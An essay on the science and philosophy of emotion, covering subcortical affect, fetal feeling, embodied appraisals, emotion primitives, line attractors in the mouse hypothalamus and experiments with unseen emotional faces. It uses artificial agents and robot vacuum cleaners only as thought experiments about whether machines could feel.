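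*Temporal depth in a coherent self and in depersonalization*, a theoretical paper on what it calls the Core Self, expresses this experience as "I feel like this". The creature has no words or images of objects, but it can tell hunger from pain and try to relieve whichever it feels. This is close to the pre-reflective self-awareness that Sartre and Zahavi describe, except that the paper also locates it in the brain.

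Solms derives a self from something even simpler. Any system that keeps itself going must have a boundary with its surroundings and must respond to whatever threatens to break it down. It therefore has interests of its own, since running out of oxygen is bad for the animal in the fire and does not matter to the rest of the universe. However, Solms accepts that such systems can exist without consciousness. The boundary determines whose good is at stake, but something else must explain why that creature has a sense of its feelings as its own. If the affective core provides this sense, a rat could feel a danger as its own without the self-schema that LeDoux and Brown require.

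Children first recognise themselves in a mirror at about 18 to 24 months, and developmental psychologists often take this as a sign of selfhood. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, think that the test mostly measures spatial reasoning, because a child who has only ever found herself inside her own body has to understand that she also appears in a mirror on the wall.

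### Feeling before birth

Sal-Sarria and his colleagues argue that feeling begins earlier still, in the last three months of pregnancy. In their view it requires two systems. One is the ascending reticular activating system, a network of more than two dozen clusters of cells in the brainstem that keeps the rest of the brain awake. The other is the PAG, which makes being awake feel good or bad. Both mature well before the cortex:

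| Week of pregnancy | In the brainstem | In the fetus's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | The first cells of the arousal system appear, and cells near the future PAG begin to make an enzyme needed for dopamine and noradrenaline | No sign of a mind |
| 8 to 12 | Fibres grow out towards the thalamus and cortex | No sign of a mind |
| 12 to 15 | Spontaneous electrical activity increases | Weak evidence at most |
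| 19 to 28 | The PAG has receptors for opioids and serotonin by week 19, and the brainstem begins to myelinate on a large scale | Sleep with rapid eye movements from about week 23; the fetus stops responding to a repeated vibration but responds to a new one |
| 28 to 40 | Connections multiply, and both systems approach their finished form | Organised cycles of sleep and waking |

Most of the cortex acquires its myelin after birth, and the prefrontal regions may keep maturing into a person's twenties. Some writers take the missing myelin as evidence that a fetus cannot be conscious. Sal-Sarria and his colleagues reply, citing Singer and Damasio, that the nerves responsible for feeling mostly work without myelin. They also reject the idea that a surge of noradrenaline at birth first wakes the brain, because the fetus already responds to touch and vibration. They regard the evidence from weeks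 23 to 28 as suggestive, but too weak for a firm claim.

If emotional feelings arise below the cortex, a fetus could suffer during an operation in the womb. Surgeons would then have a reason to relieve its pain beyond suppressing its reflexes, and the same would apply to newborn babies. A doctor unconvinced by the theory might well give pain relief anyway, because withholding it from a creature that can suffer is a serious mistake.

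The order of development is weaker evidence for the theory itself. A baby has to breathe and regulate its heartbeat as soon as it is born, and the brainstem controls both, so we would expect the brainstem to mature early whether or not it produced feelings. The cortex is also active before birth. From about week 24, recordings show bursts of activity as connections grow between the thalamus and the cortex, and the later cycles of sleep and waking appear in cortical activity too. Someone who thinks feeling needs a working but not mature cortex could therefore choose much the same date for when feeling begins. The argument for feeling before birth depends mainly on the claim that the arousal system and the PAG are enough for feeling, which the timing of development cannot establish.

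### Could the circuits work without feeling?

The physiologist Walter Hess found that stimulating a cat's hypothalamus could make the cat attack as if enraged, and he called this "sham rage". Panksepp reports that Hess later said he had privately believed the cats were angry, but chose the term so that behaviourists, who thought that science could not study feelings, would not marginalise his work.

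Critics of Panksepp think the word "sham" may have been accurate, or at least that nobody has shown otherwise. A circuit can produce the hissing, the raised fur and the attack without any anger. LeDoux's survival circuits work in this way, and Barrett has suggested that Panksepp's systems only control behaviour.

Panksepp replies that the systems do more than move muscles. Animals learn to seek or avoid stimulation of these systems, just as they seek or avoid things that feel good or bad. Behaviourists would say that the stimulation "reinforces" the behaviour, but Panksepp objects that reinforcement is the name of a training procedure, and that nobody has found a separate brain process corresponding to it. Humans normally experience rewards and punishments consciously. He thinks anyone who says rats experience them unconsciously should explain how they still produce the same kind of learning.

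This shifts the burden of proof too quickly. A few lines of code can make a machine repeat whatever raises a stored number, so that it learns from reward without feeling anything. A rat isn't such a machine, though, and Panksepp's better argument is that its circuits closely resemble ours. When surgeons stimulate the corresponding regions in people, the patients often report strong emotions. The simplest explanation, he says, is that these circuits produce feelings in both species, whereas a cortical readout adds an extra step. But LeDoux and Brown think every conscious experience needs such a readout, even seeing an apple, so they don't consider it extra. The patients also have a cortex, and to find out whether they needed it, we have to look at what happens to feeling when the cortex is damaged or missing.

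Solms tries to show that feeling could not be left out. He says it makes sense to ask why the brain's processing of colour doesn't go on "in the dark", but nobody has heard of a feeling that its owner doesn't feel. That follows from the meaning of the word "feeling", but the critic is asking whether a state that nobody feels could do the same job. Solms grants that this is conceivable, but replies that moving around without legs is also conceivable, although animals in fact walk on them. The comparison is of limited help, because we can see that a rat has legs but can't see whether it has feelings.

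In their 2026 paper, Solms and his colleagues add that swapping someone's pleasures and pains would soon lead to fatal choices, whereas swapping red and green might make no difference. They concede that this shows only what a feeling must be like if it exists.

His group has also tried out part of the theory in an artificial agent. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) simulated a creature that forages on a small grid and needs food, water and air. Its readings of its own body are unreliable, and it can sharpen one only by blurring the others. When it sharpened the reading for the need it judged most urgent, it survived 41 per cent of its trials, compared with 20 per cent when it treated all the readings alike. Sharpening the least urgent one was worse than either. A follow-up on a similar grid, *Two Routes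 to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), compared sharper readings with stronger wants, so that a thirsty creature valued water more. On average, the creature lasted for 56 per cent of an episode with neither change, 83 per cent with sharper readings, 67 per cent with stronger wants and 94 per cent with both, though the gain from stronger wants alone may have been due to chance. These results support the idea that a creature with competing needs does better if it attends to the most pressing one. They are not evidence of feeling, and neither paper claims they are. Solms and his colleagues predict that their agent would also keep returning to a place whose cues had once meant relief, as animals return to places where they have received cocaine. They do not report testing this, and they say that an unfeeling agent with a faulty sensor could behave the same way.

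They would judge the agent by its mechanism instead. It has access only to signals from its body, so it must act on an estimate of its needs that may be wrong. They argue that this gives the agent a point of view, and that it may plausibly feel something when it drifts away from the state it prefers. But one could build a robot vacuum cleaner with an unreliable battery gauge and dust sensor that adjusted its trust in each while choosing whether to recharge or empty itself. If the vacuum cleaner feels nothing, Solms has to say what the agent has that the vacuum cleaner lacks. If it does feel something, then feeling depends on keeping track of one's needs, and the brainstem is only one of many places where it can arise.

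## The view that tracking what matters is enough

The robot vacuum cleaner is awkward for Solms because he wants to explain feeling. Some philosophers and neuroscientists want to explain emotion instead, and think a creature can have an emotion without feeling it. Prinz emphasises how an emotion tracks what matters to an organism, while Scarantino, Adolphs and the neuroscientist David Anderson emphasise how it gets the organism ready to act.

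### Embodied appraisals

Prinz sets out his theory in a chapter of *Philosophy and the Emotions*, edited by Hatzimoysis (2003). He starts from a puzzle about what fear requires. Like the judgement theorists, he thinks that fear is about danger and responds to reasons. But a coiled shape on a path can set someone's heart racing before she recognises a snake, and Prinz thinks the parts of the brain behind this first reaction are too simple to hold concepts such as loss or blame. So fear seems to require less than a judgement but more than James's bodily feelings, which aren't about danger.

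Prinz takes his solution from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of how mental states come to be about things. A smoke detector will beep if someone strikes a match beside it, but the beep represents smoke from a fire, because the detector was designed to detect fires. In general, a state represents whatever it is "set up to be set off by".

When the woman hears the growl, her heart pounds, her muscles tense, and some state of her brain registers these changes. Prinz argues that this state also represents danger. Creatures keep track of such bodily changes, he says, because they tend to happen when something important is going on, and this pattern of changes tends to happen when there is danger. Because the state represents danger by way of the body, Prinz calls it an embodied appraisal. An appraisal, in his sense, is any mental state that represents a relation between an organism and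 its surroundings that bears on the organism's well-being.

This helps answer the question Deigh left open about what scary things have in common apart from frightening us. Snakes, darkness and angry faces don't look alike, but on Prinz's account they set off the same bodily pattern because they were all hazards to our ancestors, so a creature can have a danger detector without any concept of danger. The antelope that ignores a grenade still has a danger detector, just as a smoke detector is still a smoke detector if it misses a fire behind a closed door. Once people acquire the concept of danger, a judgement can set off the old pattern too, as when someone decides that a newly elected politician is dangerous. Prinz treats such judgements as causes of fear, not as parts of it.

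The weakest step in Prinz's theory is the claim that a state that tracks the body represents danger. Barrett and Lida argue that the brain monitors the heart because it has to manage the body's energy. If they are right, the state's function may be to represent the heart instead of danger. Dretske's test depends here on evolutionary history, so either answer is hard to check. Prinz's theory may also tie fear too closely to the body. Adolphs points out that someone who is completely paralysed can be afraid, so fear does not require muscle movement. Prinz can reply that a paralysed person's heart may still race, or follow Damasio in saying that the brain can react as if the body had changed.

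### Motive states

For Prinz, the body gets ready first and the emotion registers this. In *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, Scarantino (2018) holds instead that the emotion gets the body ready. He describes basic fear as an inherited programme that produces an urge to deal with a threat and gives that urge priority over whatever else the creature was doing. Learning can change both what triggers the programme and how the creature responds.

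Paul Ekman, the best-known basic emotion theorist, thought learning could affect only the start of an emotion. Once the emotion was under way, he expected a fixed set of expressions, bodily changes and actions to follow. Scarantino thinks this never made much evolutionary sense, because a creature may need to hide from one danger and run from another. Only a few threats, such as something looming suddenly, call for the same instant response every time.

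Scarantino also limits his theory to "basic fear", one kind of fear among others. Psychologists similarly found that "memory" covers several systems and gave them separate names, such as short-term memory. Barrett's evidence that the states people call fear vary enormously then doesn't count against his theory, just as facts about long-term memory don't refute a theory of short-term memory. This sounds rather like the Elastic Strategy that Scarantino criticised in the judgement theorists. He guards against it by requiring the narrower category to stay close to the ordinary one and to support interesting scientific generalisations. Whether basic fear meets the second requirement depends on experiments.

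A single state could both represent what matters, as in Prinz's account, and direct action, as in Scarantino's. Adolphs includes among the features of emotion a kind of representation that does both. Philosophers call it a pushmi-pullyou representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The woman's fear would then represent the danger and direct her to deal with it.

### Telling an emotion from a reflex

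Readiness to act is not enough for emotion, because a knee-jerk would then be an emotion. Anderson, who studies flies and mice, and Adolphs, who studies people, wanted criteria they could both use. In *A Framework for Studying Emotions across Species* (2014), they proposed that emotions share certain general properties, called emotion primitives, which researchers can look for in animals very unlike us. Five of these primitives matter most here.

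Valence, in their use, means that a state moves a creature towards something or away from it, whether or not the state is pleasant or unpleasant to be in. Priority means that the state can take over behaviour before the creature has had time to work out what to do. A scalable state comes in degrees, and a persistent one lasts for some time and can outlast its cause. Generalisation means that many different things can bring the state about and that it can lead to many different responses. In his 2026 paper, Adolphs compares reflexes and emotions with a case in between, the courtship displays of birds:

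| Feature | Reflex | Bird courtship | Fear in a mammal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Priority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persistence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scalability | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Generalisation | No | Hardly | Yes |

Adolphs thinks that emotions inherited valence and priority from reflexes. In his view, generalisation depends on a fan-in/fan-out architecture like that of the periaqueductal gray (PAG), where many inputs converge on a narrow middle stage and then spread to many outputs.

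A mouse's response to a hawk shows how an animal can track what matters. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, gathers evidence of an approaching threat from a spreading shadow overhead or from other mice's alarm calls as they get louder. Cells in the periaqueductal gray (PAG) receive this signal, and when it passes a threshold the mouse either runs or freezes, depending partly on whether it has somewhere to hide. Sight and hearing thus feed into a single quantity, roughly how near the danger is, which can lead to different actions. In crayfish, by contrast, a few cells called command neurons trigger an all-or-nothing escape.

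Adolphs also excludes hunting in zebrafish larvae. The hunting is coordinated and lasts for some time, but a narrow set of visual cues triggers it. Barrett and Finlay were impressed by how flexibly the same larvae escape. So it may make more sense to ask whether a particular state in an animal is an emotion than whether the animal has emotions.

Adolphs accepts that the boundary of emotion is partly a matter of choice. He leaves out hunger, thirst and pain because they aren't about anything in the creature's surroundings, while Denton counted them among the first emotions. Researchers can test whether a state is graded or persistent, but they have to decide how many such features it needs to count as an emotion.

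### The rate of progress

These features don't explain what makes a state positive or negative in the first place. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed an answer in 1990. They took it from control theory, the study of systems that keep a quantity near a target. Suppose that a creature has a goal and registers the gap between its present situation and that goal. Carver and Scheier held that affect depends on whether the gap is closing faster or slower than expected:

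affect = actual closing rate − expected closing rate

A student has 40 pages left to read and expects to read five an hour. In the first hour she reads four, which closes the gap to her goal by 4, so her affect is 4 − 5 = −1 and she is a little frustrated. In the second hour she reads six, so her affect is 6 − 5 = +1. Her friend has only 10 pages left and also expects to read five an hour, but reads two, so the friend's affect is 2 − 5 = −3. The formula explains how people can feel good a long way from a goal and bad when they have almost reached it. Carver and Scheier extended the idea to threats, where the creature wants to widen a gap. A deer that is losing ground to a wolf would feel worse than one that is pulling away, even if the wolf were equally close to both.

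The formula doesn't make affect persistent, because affect changes as soon as the rate does. A running average would add persistence by mixing each new value with the earlier ones. If the student's mood is half her previous mood plus half her present affect, and she starts at 0, it is −0.5 after the first hour. After the second it is half of −0.5 plus half of 1, or +0.25. She is only mildly pleased because the bad hour still counts. If she then reads exactly five pages an hour, her affect is 0, but her mood is still about +0.13 after one more hour and +0.06 after two.

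The formula fits pain less well. If a toothache has stayed the same for a month, the closing rate is zero, and if the sufferer no longer expects it to improve, the expected rate is zero too. The formula then gives an affect of zero, but the tooth still hurts. To test the theory, researchers also have to set or measure people's expectations beforehand, because otherwise they could explain any mood afterwards by choosing a suitable expectation.

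### A lasting state in the hypothalamus

The best evidence for a graded, persistent state comes from mice. A cluster of cells in the hypothalamus carries an oestrogen receptor. When researchers switch these cells on with light, a technique called optogenetics, a male mouse attacks, and when they silence the cells, it stops. In recordings from fighting mice, most of the cells responded during several phases of an encounter, and few were active only during attacks.

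In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) looked instead for a pattern across the whole population of recorded neurons. They reanalysed recordings from six male mice that wore miniature microscopes while another mouse was in the cage. A statistical model reduced each recording to seven or eight signals and estimated how quickly each would fade without further input. One signal faded far more slowly than the rest, with a time constant (the time it would take to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting level) of over 100 seconds.

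This slow signal, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed another male, 0.66 while it mounted him to assert dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked. It also stayed high between attacks. A bout of attacking lasted about five seconds, but the period of brain activity in which attacks were likely lasted about eighty. The researchers could usually tell from the signal whether a pause came between attacks or between sniffs, which a person watching the mouse could not. Among 14 mice, those whose signal faded more slowly spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77).

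Mathematicians call this pattern a line attractor. It resembles a marble in a gutter, which rolls back to the bottom if pushed up the side but stays where it is put if pushed along the gutter. The mouse's line attractor is only approximate, because the signal slowly declines after the other male has gone. When the researchers introduced a second male, the activity jumped away from the line and then returned almost to where it had been. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* found similar dynamics in one mouse's data using a different model.

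We can't tell from a model whether these cells maintain the state themselves or merely reflect signals from elsewhere. To find out, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, stimulated chosen cells under a microscope. The mouse's head had to be held still, so it couldn't fight. Instead, they let it watch other mice fight, which produces a similar slow signal. In freely moving mice, about 70 per cent of the cells that contributed to the signal were the same whether the mouse was fighting or watching.

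Once the other mice had gone, the researchers stimulated five of the cells that contributed most to the slow signal, for two seconds at a time with 20 seconds between pulses. Activity rose with each pulse and didn't return to its starting level in between, though it levelled off after the third. When they stimulated five cells that contributed to a faster signal, activity jumped briefly and then returned to its starting level. Stimulating cells chosen at random changed neither signal.

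The student's running average works in much the same way. If a signal has a time constant of 100 seconds, about 82 per cent of a pulse remains after 20 seconds, so pulses of size 1 arriving every 20 seconds would raise the signal to 1, then 1.82, then 2.49. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only about 2 per cent would remain, and the signal would fall almost to zero before the next pulse.

The persistence seems to depend on slow chemical signals. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues disrupted the cells' receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin. The mice attacked less and the line attractor disappeared, although the cells were nearly as active overall as before. The state also depends on the body's condition. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* reports that moderately hungry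 mice entered it faster and left it more slowly than well-fed ones, while it vanished in starving mice. Anderson suggests that a starving mouse can't spare the resources to fight.

These results fit the criteria for persistence and scalability well. The state also affects what the mouse does next. According to the review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, activity in this region can remain high for minutes after an intruder leaves, and a resident mouse that meets a second intruder soon afterwards is quicker to attack and more likely to do so.

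But Vinograd and colleagues saw no obvious change in behaviour when they stimulated the five cells, so they didn't show that moving the activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive. Their experiment is also weak evidence about valence, because Nair and colleagues found a similar slow signal in the same region when males mated, though mostly in different cells. A line attractor may therefore be a general way of holding the strength of a state, and other features would have to determine whether that state is anger or lust.

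### Whose well-being?

Prinz's smoke detector example suggests that the woman's fear can be about danger to her without representing her. The detector's beep means something like "smoke from a fire here, now", but no part of the beep stands for "here". The detector's location determines which place the beep is about. Similarly, an embodied appraisal can concern the organism that has it, without a self-schema, because it registers that organism's body and helps keep that organism alive.

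*Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) describes how to build such a system. The artificial agent compares its needs with its present condition, which gives it urges and a positive or negative signal. It also stores past situations with a record of how they turned out, so that a similar situation produces something like a hunch. The agent is designed not to represent itself as having internal states. It could be in a state that works like fear, and act on it, without representing that it was in that state.

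People's goals often involve thoughts about themselves. Someone who wants to be a good father may measure the gap between how he behaves and how he thinks a father should behave. Carver and Scheier's formula applies to him as it does to the student, but he couldn't have this goal without some idea of himself. Taylor's point about shame still holds for emotions that depend on such goals.

Findings in mice complicate the idea that an emotion has to concern one's own prospects. Many of the same cells respond whether a mouse is fighting or watching others fight, which suggests that the slow signal alone doesn't indicate which it is doing. But a nearby fight may well matter to a male mouse, so its state while watching could still concern its own good.

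### Would a thermostat have emotions?

If tracking were enough, a thermostat would seem to have a very simple emotion. The five criteria exclude it because it responds to one thing in one way and is either on or off. Borotschnig's conditions are also meant to exclude mere labels, such as a variable a programmer has named "fear".

A hospital fire-alarm system is harder to exclude, because it arguably meets the criteria about as well as a courting bird does. It responds to smoke, to heat and to someone pressing a button. It can sound sirens, close doors and turn on sprinklers, and it overrides the normal running of the lifts. It may have several levels of alert, and it stays on until someone resets it.

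Prinz has another answer. An appraisal, in his sense, has to bear on the well-being of the organism that makes it. A fire is bad for the patients, but the alarm has no well-being. This answer is better, but it makes the theory depend on an account of which things have well-being. The robot vacuum cleaner, which has to keep itself charged, is a harder case than the alarm.

Adolphs seems less worried by machines, since he says that an engineer would build the features of emotion into an artificial system that had to do the same job. I think defenders of the tracking view should accept that a machine could in principle have an emotion state. This sounds strange mainly because people expect emotions to be felt. But if they accept it, then showing that a machine or a mouse has an emotion in this sense does not establish that it can suffer.

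### States that nobody feels

Freud thought that emotions couldn't be unconscious because they are feelings, and many people would agree. Anderson and Adolphs's definition mentions "subjective" responses only in brackets, which, according to *Animal emotion*, shows that they don't expect every animal to have such responses. Anderson told NPR, in an interview published by Michigan Public, that feeling is "just the tip of the iceberg". An objector could say that only the feeling is emotion, and that the rest of what Anderson describes is something else.

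LeDoux says that reserving words like "fear" for feelings would avoid confusion, and Scarantino gives three replies. The first is that ordinary speech also treats emotions as causes of action, as when we say Tom shot the bear because he was afraid. This is true, but Tom presumably felt afraid too, so the example doesn't show that people recognise a fear that nobody feels.

Scarantino's second reply is that science needn't follow common sense, just as astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet regardless of what the public thought. This is a good defence of defining "fear" as a technical term. But people who ask whether a mouse is afraid usually want to know whether it feels bad, and a new definition doesn't answer that question.

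The third reply is that most emotion researchers now distinguish emotions from feelings, so LeDoux's usage would cause the misunderstandings he wants to prevent. Someone who read that fear depends on the cortex might conclude that the system for escaping danger depends on it too. This reply is probably the strongest of the three, though it concerns communication among scientists.

The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck* adds that defining emotion by conscious experience stops researchers from studying its mechanisms in other species. In the experiments it describes, rodents learn that two neutral signals go together, and then that one of them predicts something unpleasant. They then treat the other signal as a threat too, although nothing bad has ever followed it. This shows that rodents can infer a danger as well as react to one. But LeDoux could study the same inference and call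 it defensive behaviour, so his definition doesn't prevent the research.

Barrett (2019), reviewing a book by Adolphs and Anderson, makes the more serious complaint that one could replace "emotion" with "bodily control" in most of the book's sentences about the brain without changing their meaning. The criteria do pick out a special kind of control, one that is graded and persistent and can have many causes and lead to many responses, so the word "emotion" marks a real difference. But they don't show that this kind of control has much to do with what people value or dread in their own emotions.

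Scarantino is sympathetic to higher-order theories, and thinks that a basic emotion becomes conscious only when the cortex represents it. He therefore sides with LeDoux rather than Panksepp on when a creature feels something. Someone else could accept Scarantino's account of emotion and Panksepp's account of feeling.

Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, say only that states like the one they found in mice "may contribute to emotional feelings in humans". Researchers don't yet know whether human anger depends on a line attractor. If it does, they could ask people whether their anger grows as the neural activity moves along the line and lasts as long as the activity.

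## Whether affect works before awareness: unseen stimuli and timing

Unlike a mouse with a slow, persistent signal in its hypothalamus, people can say whether they feel angry, so psychologists have tried to put people into an emotion state and then ask whether they feel anything. These experiments grew out of an older argument about how much a person must know about something before liking or disliking it.

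### Zajonc and Lazarus

In the 1970s most psychologists assumed that people identify an object's features, weigh them, and only then come to like or dislike it. In 1980 the psychologist Robert Zajonc, in *Feeling and Thinking*, objected that a rabbit facing a snake has no time to consider the length of its fangs or the pattern on its skin, and has to run before it has established that the thing is a snake. Zajonc thought that people, too, could like or fear something before they knew what it was.

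He relied on an experiment described in *Affect, Cognition, and Awareness* (Murphy and Zajonc, 1993). The researchers repeatedly showed people unfamiliar figures under poor viewing conditions. Afterwards, the participants couldn't tell these figures from new ones, but when asked which they liked better, they tended to choose the ones they had been shown.

Zajonc used "cognition" to mean mental acts such as recognising a thing, picking out its features or sorting it into a category. His claim covered only preferences, the reactions that draw someone towards a thing or put her off it, and not surprise, anger, guilt or shame.

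Richard Lazarus also counted appraisal, the evaluation of what an event means for one's own well-being, as cognition. *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (Lazarus, 1991) contrasts appraisal with knowledge, which can occur without emotion. Someone may know that a dog is loose in the next town and feel nothing, because she has no stake in it. Lazarus held that no emotion occurs without appraisal, but he allowed appraisal to be automatic and unconscious. He could therefore count the rabbit's quick reaction as an appraisal, while Zajonc could hold that it involves almost no cognition.

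Their dispute was thus partly about a word and partly about what counts as an emotion. Lazarus (1984), in *On the primacy of cognition*, questioned whether sensory preferences are emotions at all. He also thought it most sensible to limit appraisal to learned evaluations, which awkwardly implies that a bird that avoids danger purely by instinct has no emotion.

Neither man thought that affect requires self-reflection. Zajonc said that affective judgements are always about the self, because "I dislike this black cat" describes the speaker's reaction to the cat, while "this cat is black" describes the cat. But someone can dislike a cat without thinking about herself. Experiments could settle only one part of the argument, which was whether an affective reaction can occur before someone is aware of its cause, or without her ever becoming aware of it.

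### Before the picture becomes visible

The superior colliculus receives signals straight from the eye, and its cells typically respond within 40 to 60 milliseconds. The primate amygdala typically takes 100 to 300 milliseconds, according to Adolphs. It mostly receives visual information that the cortex has already processed heavily.

Researchers disagree about when visual awareness forms. They usually compare the brain's electrical responses to pictures that people report seeing with its responses to similar pictures that they miss. The responses begin to differ about 200 milliseconds after a picture appears, and a larger, more widespread difference appears from about 300. Some researchers take the earlier difference as the start of awareness, and others the later one. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, warn that any such difference may reflect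 something that precedes awareness or follows it, such as preparing to answer. By either estimate, the response in the colliculus and the earliest responses in the amygdala come before awareness.

Some researchers think signals can also reach the amygdala without passing through the cortex, by going from the colliculus to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. The best evidence comes from electrodes inside people's brains. *A fast pathway for fear in human amygdala* (2016) reported that the amygdala began to respond to fearful faces after 74 milliseconds, well before the visual cortex showed a response to fear. Neutral and happy faces did not produce this early response. In *Rapid processing of invisible fearful faces in the human amygdala*, Fang and Wang masked the faces so that participants could not see them. The amygdala still responded more to fearful faces than to happy or neutral ones,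 starting at 88 milliseconds.

Adolphs acknowledges the debate but thinks this route contributes very little to the amygdala's activity. The early response may not be a general alarm for danger, because it depended on coarse visual information in fearful faces and photographs of emotionally arousing scenes did not produce it. The cortex may still have played a part even though the cortical electrodes recorded no fear response, since electrodes sample only a few places.

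The dispute about the route matters less here because a signal that passed through the cortex and reached the amygdala after 120 milliseconds would still arrive before awareness on either estimate. And a response at 74 milliseconds shows only that the amygdala reacts differently to different kinds of face, which might happen without the person ever becoming afraid.

### Smiles too brief to see

Murphy and Zajonc tested whether unseen faces could change what people like. They asked 32 students to rate Chinese characters from 1 to 5, and projected a smiling or scowling face before some of the characters. Half the students saw each face for one second. For the other half, the face lasted four milliseconds and the character then masked it. These students rated characters 3.46 on average after smiles, 2.70 after scowls and 3.06 when no face came first. The faces that lasted a second did not reliably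 change the ratings.

*Unconscious Emotions* (2021), a psychologist's post on the Replication Index blog, questions these results because four comparisons between the faces and the control conditions were all, suspiciously, only just significant. This is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because both control conditions averaged 3.06, so the four comparisons amount to little more than two. The difference between smiles and scowls was also much clearer than any of those four differences. But only 16 students saw the brief faces, and the blogger's own experiments with hidden pictures of beaches and dirty toilets found no such effect.

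A more serious doubt is whether the smiles were really invisible. Murphy and Zajonc showed the students two faces and asked which had just flashed up. The students averaged 5.78 correct out of 12, about what guessing would produce. But both faces in each pair had the same expression, so the test showed only that students couldn't recognise the person. In a later experiment, students chose much better when one face smiled and the other scowled. Murphy and Zajonc had suggested that affect might guide such choices without awareness, but the blogger attributes the better scores to smiles being extremely hard to hide.

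Even if the students saw nothing, their liking for the characters may have been an ordinary conscious feeling with a hidden cause. Winkielman and Berridge, in *Unconscious Emotion*, distinguish this from an emotion that is itself unfelt. In an example of the first kind, people who had repeatedly seen the same hidden patterns later said they were in a better mood than people who had seen different ones, but didn't know the cause. To find an unfelt emotion, researchers need a reaction that changes what people do while they report no change in how they feel.

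### The thirsty students

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tested whether unseen emotional faces change how much people drink. They asked 39 students how thirsty they were, then had them say whether each of eight neutral faces was male or female. Immediately before each neutral face, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds. These hidden faces were all happy for some students, all angry for others and all neutral for the rest. The students then rated their mood and helped themselves to a sweet lemon-lime drink, some rating their mood first and others drinking first.

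Across all the students, the hidden faces had no reliable effect on drinking. The effect appeared only in those who were thirsty. These are the estimates for a student well above average in thirst:

| Hidden faces | Poured | Drunk | Mood, from −5 (unpleasant) to 5 (pleasant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.3 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.0 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.7 |

The differences in mood were small enough to be due to chance, and they were in the opposite direction to the differences in drinking. When the students later had to pick out the hidden faces, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

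In a second experiment, 29 students took one sip and said what they would pay for a can. Thirsty students who named a price before filling in a questionnaire on 20 moods and feelings offered 38 cents after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. The questionnaire found no difference between the two groups, but the effect might already have faded by the time they filled it in. Students who filled it in before naming a price offered about the same after both kinds of face. The evidence from drinking is less open to this objection, because Winkielman and Berridge say that the faces also affected students who rated their mood before they drank.

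Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, repeated the drinking test with 50 students, showing the faces for 10 milliseconds to some and 200 to others. The students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and again mood didn't change in either group. Clearly visible faces affected drinking about as much as hidden ones, which suggests that the effect has little to do with whether people see the face. Eight photographs of smiling strangers may change mood too little for a single question to detect. Winkielman and Gogolushko call the conclusion that the faces had no effect on feeling "very tentative" and say that establishing it would ideally take much larger samples.

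An earlier experiment avoided asking about mood. The researchers told some participants that hidden pictures or background music might be distorting their feelings, so they should not rely on those feelings when rating Chinese characters. Such a warning normally stops a mood from affecting people's judgements, but the hidden faces still changed the ratings. Winkielman and Berridge conclude that the participants may have had no feeling to correct for, but the feeling may instead have been too faint to notice.

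### Blindsight

Masking always leaves some doubt about whether people glimpsed the picture. People with blindsight provide a different test. Damage to the primary visual cortex has left them blind in part or all of their visual field, yet they respond to things they say they cannot see.

In 2009 Marco Tamietto and colleagues studied two such men, D.B. and G.Y., each with damage on one side of the brain. They showed pictures of happy and fearful people to the blind side and the sighted side and measured tiny movements in the men's facial muscles. Happy pictures activated the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth, and fearful ones the muscle that draws the brows together. This happened even with pictures on the blind side, where the men reacted faster and their pupils widened more than for pictures they could see. Pictures of bodies with the faces hidden produced much the same reactions,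 so the men were not simply copying an expression.

These are clear affective reactions to things the men said they couldn't see, but with only two patients it is hard to know how common such reactions are. G.Y. has also sometimes reported a vague awareness that something was there. Brow movements don't show whether a man feels uneasy, so these results are better evidence that affect can have an unseen cause than that affect can go unfelt.

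### Changing the body's response to a feared animal

If bodily fear responses and reported fear depend on the same process, lowering one should lower the other. Researchers have tested this with decoded neurofeedback, a kind of brain training in which a computer reads patterns of brain activity from a scanner. Participants earn more money by making a disc on a screen grow larger. They are not told that the disc grows when their brain activity resembles a particular pattern, such as the one a picture of a spider would produce.

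Ai Koizumi and colleagues published the first such study of fear in 2016. They gave 17 volunteers mild electric shocks along with two visual patterns, so that both patterns made them sweat. Over three days of training, the volunteers earned money when activity in their visual cortex resembled the response to one of the patterns. Afterwards that pattern produced less sweating and a weaker response in the amygdala than the other, although the volunteers hadn't worked out what the training was for.

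In 2018 Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues trained people who were already afraid of animals such as snakes or spiders to produce target patterns of brain activity. They worked out these patterns from other people's brains, so the training did not require participants to look at the animals they feared. Afterwards, participants sweated less and their amygdalas responded less to the target animal, but the fear they reported did not reliably change.

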